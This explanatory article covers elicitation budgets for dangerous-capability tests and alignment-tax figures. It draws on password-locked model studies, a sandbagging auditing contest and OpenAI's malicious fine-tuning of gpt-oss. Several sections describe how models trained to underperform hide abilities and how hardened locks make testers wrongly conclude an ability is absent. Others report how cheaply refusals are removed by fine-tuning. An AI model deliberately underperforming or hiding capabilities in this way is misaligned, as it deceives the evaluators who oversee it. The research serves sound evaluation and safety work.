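# The elicitation budget in dangerous-capability testing and in alignment-tax accounting

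## What an elicitation budget is and why its verdict reverses

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show an ability that it does not show by default, through better prompts, added tools or further training. An elicitation budget is the money, computing power, data, skill, time and model access that a tester allows for that work before giving a verdict. Testers of dangerous capabilities set such a budget when they test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers who measure how much useful ability safety work has removed from a model must also choose a budget, though they seldom call it that. In both cases, a model fails at a task, somebody tries to make it succeed, and the amount of effort they put in can determine what they report.

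A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a developer adjusts the weights on a very broad collection of text until the model predicts text well. This stage supplies most of what the model can do. Fine-tuning is any later round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn the text predictor into an assistant, and also for safety training, which steers the model away from harmful answers. Much of safety training concerns refusals, in which the model declines a request, such as one for help with a poison. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence as pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and often a further stage in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

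Safety training changes how a model responds, but it may or may not remove the underlying ability. A low test score doesn't show which has happened, because a model that declines every chemistry question gets the same score as one that knows no chemistry. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent ability can be indistinguishable from an absent one in default behaviour alone. The difference is in the resources required, since eliciting a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, whereas teaching an absent one takes more information.

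An ability that a model no longer shows is *suppressed* if a tester can recover it within the stated budget and *lost* if not. The label depends on the budget, so the same ability can count as lost at $100 and suppressed at $1,000 without any change in the model.

The elicitation methods that use the fewest resources require no training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, lists prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line, drawing several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. According to research the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

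Even the wording of a question changes the score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts an ability as latent if at least one rewording of a question gets the right answer, and compares this lenient score with a strict score for reliable ability. The gap between the two tends to be widest for mid-performing models and remains visible in strong ones. The lenient score is often the relevant one for a dangerous-capability test, since a determined person can keep rewording a question until something works, provided they can recognise a right answer. The strict score is more useful to a customer who wants a dependable assistant.

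### What people can do with a model

What a given sum can achieve depends on the access level, meaning what a person can do with the model. Most users of a commercial chatbot can only send prompts and read the replies. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, in which the customer supplies examples and the company trains a separate version on its own machines without handing over the weights. A person who holds the weights can change them directly, in any way, until the money runs out. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has that option, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

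*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack on a 2023 model through OpenAI's hosted service that compromised safety training for less than $0.20. *MAIAM* nevertheless describes removal as far cheaper, as well as irreversible, once the weights are public. The two figures cannot show whether it is cheaper, because they come from different models and because undoing safety training may mean anything from a few more harmful answers to no refusals at all.

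A model without its refusals will attempt a dangerous task, but somebody still has to check whether it succeeds. The budget needed to remove refusals therefore doesn't show how much is needed to obtain a dangerous ability.

### The alignment tax and the recovered fraction

The *alignment tax* is the useful ability lost, or the extra cost incurred, because a developer made a model safer or better aligned with what people want from it. The reference page LessWrong's *alignment tax* uses the term in this broad sense and includes developers' time and extra compute along with reduced performance. Jan Leike, in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates a performance tax from a development tax (researchers' effort, compute, payment for human feedback) and from the delay before a company can deploy the model. Elicitation bears mostly on performance, for which Sun and colleagues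 give a formula. They take the score of the pre-trained model on a set of general tests and subtract the score of the same model after safety training. In the wording used from here on:

*alignment tax = reference score − aligned score*

The reference score belongs to the comparison model, usually the same model before safety training. The choice of comparison model matters, and practice can depart from the definition. Sun and colleagues compared their safety-trained models with versions that had already gone through instruction training, not with the raw pre-trained ones. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, two stages of ordinary safety training raised the score on a test of resistance to harmful requests from 56.59 to 99.87. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 67.28 to 57.12 after the first stage and to 43.25 after the second, a tax of about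 24 points. The tax was about 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose by about 4 points, making the tax negative. A single figure for a model's alignment tax therefore omits a good deal of variation between tests, even before anyone has tried to recover the losses.

Most published figures are just that subtraction. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems had a "safety tax" of at most 4 percentage points in average performance over seven common tests. This is the drop in score with no attempt to recover it, so it is the tax at a budget of zero.

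Once somebody does attempt recovery, one needs a measure of how much came back. Let *b* be the budget, and let the score at *b* be the best score that the tester gets out of the aligned model for that budget. Then

*recovered fraction at b = (score at b − aligned score) / (reference score − aligned score)*

*residual loss at b = reference score − score at b*

A recovered fraction of 0 means the elicitation closed none of the gap, and a fraction of 1 means the aligned model has caught up with the reference. The fraction is useful for comparing tests with different scales, but it is unreliable when the original gap is small. With the 2-point gap on MMLU, one point of measurement noise shifts the fraction by almost 0.5. The fraction has no sensible meaning when the tax is negative.

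A recovered fraction can also make the aligned model look better than it is if the reference model gets no elicitation. Better prompts and tools help models without safety training too, so a tester who spends $1,000 on the aligned model and nothing on its predecessor will count some of the ordinary benefit of good prompting as recovery. For a fair comparison, both models should get the same elicitation before the reference score is measured.

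### Two questions about the same score

A dangerous-capability tester chooses a threshold, a score at which the model would give serious help to a threat actor (the person or group the test assumes will try to misuse it). If the score at *b* reaches the threshold, the tester counts the hazard as present. Alignment-tax accounting looks at the residual loss at *b*, without a threshold.

If testers keep the best result found, the score at *b* cannot fall as *b* grows. A larger budget can therefore change "hazard absent" to "hazard present" but not the reverse, and it can shrink the residual loss but not increase it. So a large budget is the cautious choice for someone worried about hazards, while a small one is cautious for someone worried about the loss. This pairing is an inference from two mostly separate bodies of work, and none of the works named here states it in this form.

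It is well established that dangerous-capability testing should avoid under-elicitation, which means testing with so little effort that the model looks less able than it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability elicitation as finding the score that someone could likely reach with effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's, whether by fine-tuning, prompting or using more computation when the model is run. Part of its argument for making this effort is that if a company releases a model after light testing and someone later finds a better technique, the company learns too late that its safeguards were insufficient.

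The same work acknowledges, however, that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. Using more resources than the likely threat actor is conservative, but the work describes this as probably too conservative and not a good use of effort, and it leaves the right amount as an open question. With enough data and compute, a tester starts teaching the model an ability instead of drawing one out, and a passing score then reflects the tester's training data as much as the model. That score may still matter if a threat actor could get the same data, but it is a poor guide to what the safety training did.

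In alignment-tax accounting, the error to avoid is understating what users lose. Customers will mostly send an aligned model ordinary prompts. If the developer measured the tax after weeks of expert work to recover performance, and the version on sale did not get the benefit of that work, the published figure will understate the customers' loss. A small budget guards against this, but it can inflate the tax and so weaken the case for safety training. Leike points out that taxes discourage the adoption of alignment techniques, especially in a competitive market, where even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. A developer who measures a 20-point loss at a budget of zero would be wrong to abandon the safety training if a little fine-tuning would have restored 16 of those points.

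Neither rule of caution determines how large the elicitation budget should be. In dangerous-capability testing, the budget could match the effort a threat actor can make, while in measuring the alignment tax it could match the effort a developer will actually make before release, provided that the recovered model stays safe. Developers and threat actors have different means, and the AI Security Institute finds that threat actors themselves vary widely in technical skill, in the expertise needed to judge the model's answers, and in access to computing power. People also disagree about whose access should count.

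### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has put a model through safety training and runs two tests on it. One measures a benign ability, such as writing ordinary software, and the other measures a hazardous ability, with a danger threshold of 50. Higher scores mean more ability on both tests.

| Test | Reference score | Aligned score | Score at $100 | Score at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
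| Benign | 80 | 60 | 64 | 76 |
| Hazard (threshold 50) | 70 | 10 | 22 | 58 |

On the benign test, the alignment tax is 20 points. Spending $100 recovers 4 of them, a fraction of 0.2, and leaves a loss of 16. Spending $1,000 recovers 16, a fraction of 0.8, and leaves a loss of 4. The hazard test starts with a gap of 60 points. Spending $100 recovers 12 of them and spending $1,000 recovers 48, the same fractions as on the benign test, so safety training has held up equally well on both.

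Raising the budget nevertheless makes one verdict better for the developer and the other worse. At $100, the hazard is absent, since 22 is below 50, but the loss from safety training looks large, at 16 points. At $1,000, that loss looks small, but the hazard is present.

The developer can get both favorable results by using a $1,000 budget to measure the tax and a $100 budget to test for the hazard. It can then report a loss of 4 points and no dangerous capability, and neither measurement is false. A critic who swapped the budgets could report a loss of 16 points and a dangerous capability, from the same model and the same table. The developer may have honest reasons for unequal spending, since a company earns money from benign abilities and has teams working on them anyway. But a reader who sees only the two verdicts can't tell whether the developer had such reasons or chose the budgets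 to get favorable results.

The low tax also understates the total cost, because it leaves out the $1,000 spent on elicitation. Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's score. If the model must always produce two answers so that the better one can be chosen, the tax is 100%. On that accounting, a full recovery still leaves a tax, now measured in spending rather than lost points. A single round of fine-tuning before release spreads its cost over all later users, whereas the cost of extra computation on every question grows with use, so the accounts should record which of the two the $1,000 paid for.

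In the hazard test, the tester can lower the threshold instead of spending more. With a threshold of 20 instead of 50, the score of 22 at $100 would have counted as a hazard. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, recommends sufficiently conservative thresholds for a related reason. A nation state may own high-quality data, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities, that the evaluators cannot get for any reasonable sum. A lower threshold partly makes up for effort that the tester could not match, but it is hard to know how far to lower it without some idea of how steeply the score would have risen.

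The same table gives a rough reading of *tamper resistance*, which is how much further training a safeguard withstands before the removed ability returns. If the money is spent on fine-tuning, the hazardous ability crosses the threshold somewhere between $100 and $1,000. A better safeguard would raise that figure, ideally while leaving the benign ability easy to recover. The two scores need not rise together as they do here, and a developer who could hold the hazard score at 22 while the benign score climbed to 76 would have both good results at the same budget. That is difficult to demonstrate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several proposed techniques for making open-weight models resistant to harmful modification and notes that researchers still struggle to evaluate their robustness reliably.

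A verdict should at least be reported with its budget. Under the safety case template, developers should document the elicitation process and submit the record, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% on this point because it linked elicitation effort to the resources of threat actors. The assessment called for more detail on those resources and on specifics such as the compute used for fine-tuning. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded the results of attacks on models along with the access assumed and the number of attempts allowed, where the studies gave these details. They also recommend fixing the attempt budget in advance, which matters most in a case like the invented one, where a developer who has already seen the table could pick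 the most favorable cell in each row.

### What the word "tax" covers

Writers disagree about which losses to call an "alignment tax". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, uses the term only for suppressed ability, where the knowledge is still in the weights but training has constrained the model's answers so that it is harder to bring out. He calls the loss catastrophic forgetting, an older term from neural network research, when later training has overwritten the knowledge. His test is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. He counts the loss as a tax if the ability returns, and as forgetting if even many examples cannot restore it.

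Other authors do not make this distinction. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats the tax as a kind of forgetting (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers). *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) performs the same subtraction as Sun and colleagues, reference minus aligned, but calls the result "catastrophic forgetting", although its title uses the term "alignment tax". Sun and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the tax to interference of the kind that causes forgetting, but they allow for other sources, such as the choice of training data and how developers calibrate refusals.

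Roitman's distinction is useful because the remedies differ: suppression calls for a lighter constraint or a better prompt, and real erasure calls for retraining. But as a test, it depends on an unstated budget. "Many examples" is an amount of effort, and a capability that fifty examples in a prompt fail to recover may be recovered by fine-tuning on a thousand. His own table lists fine-tuning as a way to partially reverse the tax, which again moves the boundary between suppression and erasure. Another of his tests classes a loss as forgetting if the original model succeeds and the fine-tuned one fails completely, but a model that still had the knowledge and refused every question of a certain kind would also meet that criterion.

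There is also evidence that some forgetting is not complete erasure. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes cases in which training on a new task mainly disrupts the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answers, while the deeper representations of the old task remain. The paper uses "alignment" to mean a model's fit to a task, not safety, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it does show why a collapse in scores is weak evidence of erasure.

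The broad meaning is more practical for comparing budgets. Under it, the alignment tax is the whole gap between the reference score and the aligned score. The part a tester recovers for a stated sum is "suppressed" and the rest is "lost", a division that requires no claim about the inside of the model. A tester who spends $1,000 without recovering an ability knows that it is lost at $1,000, but cannot say whether it is gone or hidden unless the experimenters hid it themselves.

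## Password-locked models, where the hidden ability is known

One way to check an elicitation method is to hide a model's ability and see how much of it the method recovers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They could measure the hidden ability by using the password, and so could tell how much of it an elicitation method missed without the password.

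### Building the lock

The researchers started with open-weight models of about seven billion parameters and paired each with a weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. They fine-tuned the weak model until it at least attempted the tasks. Then they fine-tuned the stronger model to give a strong answer when the prompt contained the password, and the weak model's answer when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem.

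The locked model's score with the password is the reference score, and its score without the password is the starting point. Both scores come from the same weights, so there is no need to choose a separate comparison model. The experiments covered four main tasks and used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final scoring.

| Task | Problems | Model that was locked | Demonstrations used to unlock it | What came back |
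|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4's answers | Nearly all |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4's answers | Nearly all |
| Code critiques (explaining what is wrong with a program) | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference critiques | A large gap remained |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | Nearly all, after a few hundred examples |

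### How few demonstrations it took

The researchers fine-tuned each locked model on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers, repeating them many times and never using the password. On tasks that call for a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, it took a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

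The locked model never reached its ceiling on code critiques, probably because of the quality of the demonstrations. With the password, it had learned to imitate strong critiques from a second model, which the researchers had improved with reinforcement learning until it did better than one trained only on the reference critiques. When they used the second model's critiques as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its ceiling. A tester who had only the reference critiques would have underestimated its ability.

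Poor demonstrations had a similar effect on the other tasks. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their ceilings, and adding more of the same answers didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to answer as the demonstrator does, so a weak demonstrator holds the score down. In a published safety test, Anthropic measured some of Claude 3's dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked-model results weaken the conclusions that such a test can support. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people can't write good demonstrations for tasks that no person can do.

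Where good demonstrations exist, the elicitation budget is small. Each fine-tuning run on the long-answer tasks took about one hour on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and most of the computing across the experiments went on scoring the results. A dangerous-capability tester would have to count an ability this easy to recover as one the model has. If the ability had been lost through safety training, the model's owner could restore it with little computing.

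The finding has held up on larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, could be detected. One team locked some models, and another team tried to identify them without the passwords. Both locked models in the main contest were made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the 2024 models. A single correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden ability on that task.

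Fine-tuning can raise a locked model's score by more than the password does. On a set of hacking exercises, one locked model gained 13 points from the password but about 35 from training on one demonstration, a recovered fraction of roughly 2.7. Some models that had never been locked also improved, by about 10 points on certain tests. On tic-tac-toe, training brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an ability was suppressed, unless the reference model got the same training.

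The contest also limited working time, which affected the verdict. The testing team had 80 person-hours for the phase in which it could train the models, and ran out before training on the hacking exercises. It classed the model that underperformed on those exercises as harmless. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would probably have been enough to catch that model.

### Reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations

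A tester who has no good answers may still be able to recognise one, and can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one simple version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems per round, then fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers before the next round. Fifty rounds required 32,000 checked answers. A reinforcement learning run took about three hours on one chip, compared with one hour for training on demonstrations.

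This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and critiques, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were right often enough. In mathematics, a model that imitated Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A model that gets one answer in 100 right would produce about six correct answers in a round of 640, while one that gets one in 100,000 right would probably produce none in all fifty rounds.

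A few demonstrations of middling quality can provide the missing start. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ryd and others have since recovered almost all the hidden performance of locked models using only a weaker model, which supplied the first examples and then judged the answers. This removes much of the need for expert demonstrators, at least for models that weren't built to resist elicitation.

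The locked models may still make reinforcement learning look easier than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their weak models to imitate strong answers, which left some correct attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. A naturally suppressed ability might leave none. Taylor and colleagues add that a sandbagging model could fail so consistently during training that it never produces a success to reinforce. Checking answers can also be a bottleneck, because a computer can run 32,000 programs against test cases but nobody could test 32,000 laboratory protocols.

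### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

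A locked model has its locked ability under this definition, because the password doesn't help solve the problem. Fine-tuning in these experiments stands in for a prompt that the tester hasn't found. The definition also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since there might always be another prompt to try.

As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition covers abilities that somebody could exploit by sending prompts, or that a misaligned model could use, but not abilities that people with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service could easily elicit by fine-tuning and then exploit. If safety training has suppressed an ability so thoroughly that no prompt recovers it, but $200 of fine-tuning does, the model doesn't possess the ability under this definition. A tester who expects the weights to become public still has to count it, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned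 its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. The definition is reasonable when people can only send prompts, but a developer who used it for an open-weight release would understate the hazard.

### When recovering one ability recovers others

In the 2024 experiments, unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra or biology, and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, the other domains recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had covered all of them. On MMLU, recovery in the other domains varied but was usually strong. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, training on one task also unlocked the other.

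More surprisingly, unlocking still spread when each domain had its own password. The researchers suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers remained more salient to the model than the difference within biology, even when the training was meant to separate the two. If so, the locking had created something close to a single switch for good answers, which a demonstration in any subject could flip. This result is less secure than the one for a single password, because the locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with. The suppression also spread to a domain that the researchers left out of the locking data, and that domain was no easier to unlock than the others.

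*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports more direct evidence of a shared switch, this time with a hazardous subject among those tested. The method alters a few of a model's internal values while it runs, which requires access to the weights but no retraining. On eleven locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. A signal derived from school science questions also restored hidden answers on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Across four sets of questions and models of up to 14 billion weights, average recovery was between 91% and 98% when the signal came from a different subject, about the same as when it came from the subject being tested.

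In those models, a single lock covered both subjects. Recovery fell to between 48% and 76% when Le and colleagues transferred the signal to a model they had locked separately. It fell to about zero when they took the signal from a model that was underperforming because of a prompt instruction and applied it to one with a fine-tuned lock. The switch seems to be much more specific to how someone suppressed the ability than to the subject.

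A lock can also be narrow enough that demonstrations of one task don't restore ability on another. One of the two locked models in Taylor and colleagues' main contest underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. The other underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and demonstrations of other tasks restored almost none of that ability.

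These results matter to a developer whose safety training has suppressed a benign ability and a dangerous one together, such as ordinary biology and the biology of weapons. Recovering ordinary biology with a few demonstrations may bring back the hazardous knowledge too, so reducing the alignment tax this way would also recreate the hazard. A threat actor may also need less skill than it seems. Few people can write a correct demonstration of a dangerous task, but many can answer school science questions, and those answers may be enough to unlock the dangerous ability. Both points are inferences from artificial locks, and the narrow lock is a counterexample to any general rule. A developer can check its own model by repeating the hazard test after restoring the benign ability, since an earlier test wouldn't reveal the problem.

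### How far a lock resembles natural suppression

The locking data contain strong answers as well as weak ones, so training keeps reinforcing the hidden ability while teaching the model to hide it. Ordinary safety training doesn't reinforce dangerous abilities, so an ability it suppresses could fade in a way that a locked one doesn't. Greenblatt and colleagues note that strong answers may be unusually salient in a locked model, and that recovery could need many more examples where good answers are less salient. They therefore consider their results less informative about benign failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. Since most of an alignment tax is presumably benign in this sense, the one-demonstration result is weak evidence that the tax can be reversed with little training.

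A lock added by fine-tuning may also be superficial. In two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any change to the model weakened the lock. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply chains of simple functions. Models that learned the task and the lock together from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those with a lock added later, though the total was still small. It is unclear whether that ratio would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

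The basic password lock is no more robust on newer models. Finke and colleagues rebuilt it on a 2026 model and found that even fine-tuning on unrelated conversations removed it. The lock lasted much longer in a model they had hardened against retraining.

Hardening the lock can also defeat elicitation almost completely. Le and colleagues tested a lock reinforced by circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal processing, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. Their own elicitation method recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. But with the password, the model still scored within 4 percentage points of the original model. A tester without the password could have fine-tuned the model, seen little improvement, and wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

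The scoring method can mislead in the other direction, because a multiple-choice score may overstate what a threat actor would get from a damaged model. On a hardened model that other researchers had released, Le and colleagues' method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer the model chose. The recovery fell to 35% once they accounted for the model's free-form text, which was often incoherent.

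A score reached through elicitation is a firm lower bound on what a model can do. An upper bound requires more assumptions. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and others (2025) that altering a model's weights or internal values gives a more conservative estimate than prompting. But a tester can treat the best score as a ceiling only if the training covers the tasks on which the model underperforms and removes the underperformance. The first condition was not met for the narrow lock, and the second was not met for the hardened lock. In both cases the researchers knew this only because they had a password to check against.

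It isn't clear whether natural suppression is generally easier or harder to undo than a lock. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging might be harder to undo, because a model could adapt to attempts at elicitation. But safety training hides much of what it suppresses behind refusals, which may take less effort to remove. Refusals and locks also respond differently to the same training. When Taylor and colleagues' testing team trained the locked models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but the locked abilities did not return.

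An elicitation method that uses the password can look better than it would in practice. Le and colleagues recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous questions when they used a few examples of the unlocked model answering school science questions, but only about 28% with a version that needed no password. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. That work still tests on locked models, but it derives its signal without the password. The fine-tuning results from 2024 don't have this weakness, since the researchers used the password only to measure the performance ceiling.

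Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that nobody had deliberately trained. One possible test bed, which Finke and colleagues attribute to Casademunt and others (2026), is a model that a developer has censored. Such a model withholds real knowledge that nobody planted for the experiment. But it has no password, so the tester has no exact reference score and has to estimate what the model knows by other means.

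## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before releasing its weights

OpenAI had to make such an estimate in 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model with about 117 billion parameters. The model refused dangerous requests, but anyone who downloaded it could try to train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI tried this itself before the release, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

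Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI could not revoke access or add safeguards after the release. OpenAI therefore had to test a modified version in advance. The study is probably the clearest published case of a hazard budget set according to who will hold the weights. OpenAI's written safety policy also calls for setting the budget this way.

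### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect training data on dangerous subjects, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars. They also assumed that the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods to approximate the most sophisticated attackers of this kind.

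The assumption about training from scratch sets an upper limit on the budget. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, gives the reason for such a limit: an attacker with far greater resources could train or heavily repurpose a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less. In compute alone, the limit may not be far above the budget. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the budget. A lack of expertise and data would be the main obstacle keeping the richest version of this attacker from training a model from scratch.

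The profile is more specific than most. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues cover most of these, but they set no deadline, give no team size and don't report how much of the seven-figure sum they spent. Their results therefore show what the model could do by the end of training, but not how much each ability cost to reach.

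The training aimed to stop the model refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this ability out because the model was not close to the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI calls that danger level "High". In biology, a model reaches that level by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model.

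### Biology

The researchers used four main biology tests, most of them harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which was then a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other models |
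|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below o3; within noise of the three open rivals |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (experts' most common answer); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two | One point above o3; comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
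| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below o3; significantly above the open rivals |

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, the most directly dangerous of the four tests, because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it passed the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have missed this capability.

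The order of the top two models on Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss and o3, is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss and found it one point ahead of o3. OpenAI's model card for the release version lists o3 first, and Zhang says the Wallace study found o3 ahead by 1.2 points. Wallace and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals on some tests are several points wide, so a gap of this size doesn't show which model is better.

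SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further text-only tests on dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio's wider assessment also included longer design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help. OpenAI reports that the model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth in that assessment.

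The researchers used more compute on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on Tacit Knowledge.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning.

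In biology, this conclusion depended heavily on one skill, debugging laboratory procedures. METR (2025), a research non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, notes that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A model that could also debug laboratory procedures might have counted as High. METR therefore urged OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI did so, but the model still fell short of the experts.

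METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it has preregistered internal thresholds and makes the final decision holistically. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. A large elicitation budget makes a score a more credible estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but nobody outside the company can check whether the score is low enough without knowing the threshold.

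The review was limited in other ways. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI says it adopted 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent.

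### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning improved performance much less in cybersecurity. The main test was a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 easier or uncategorised challenges. Its score on the professional set rose slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI's model card gives a final score 3 percentage points below o3's.

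The researchers also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out an operation from start to finish. No model solved any of them unaided. Some models in the study succeeded with hints, but none did in the model card's tests of the release version.

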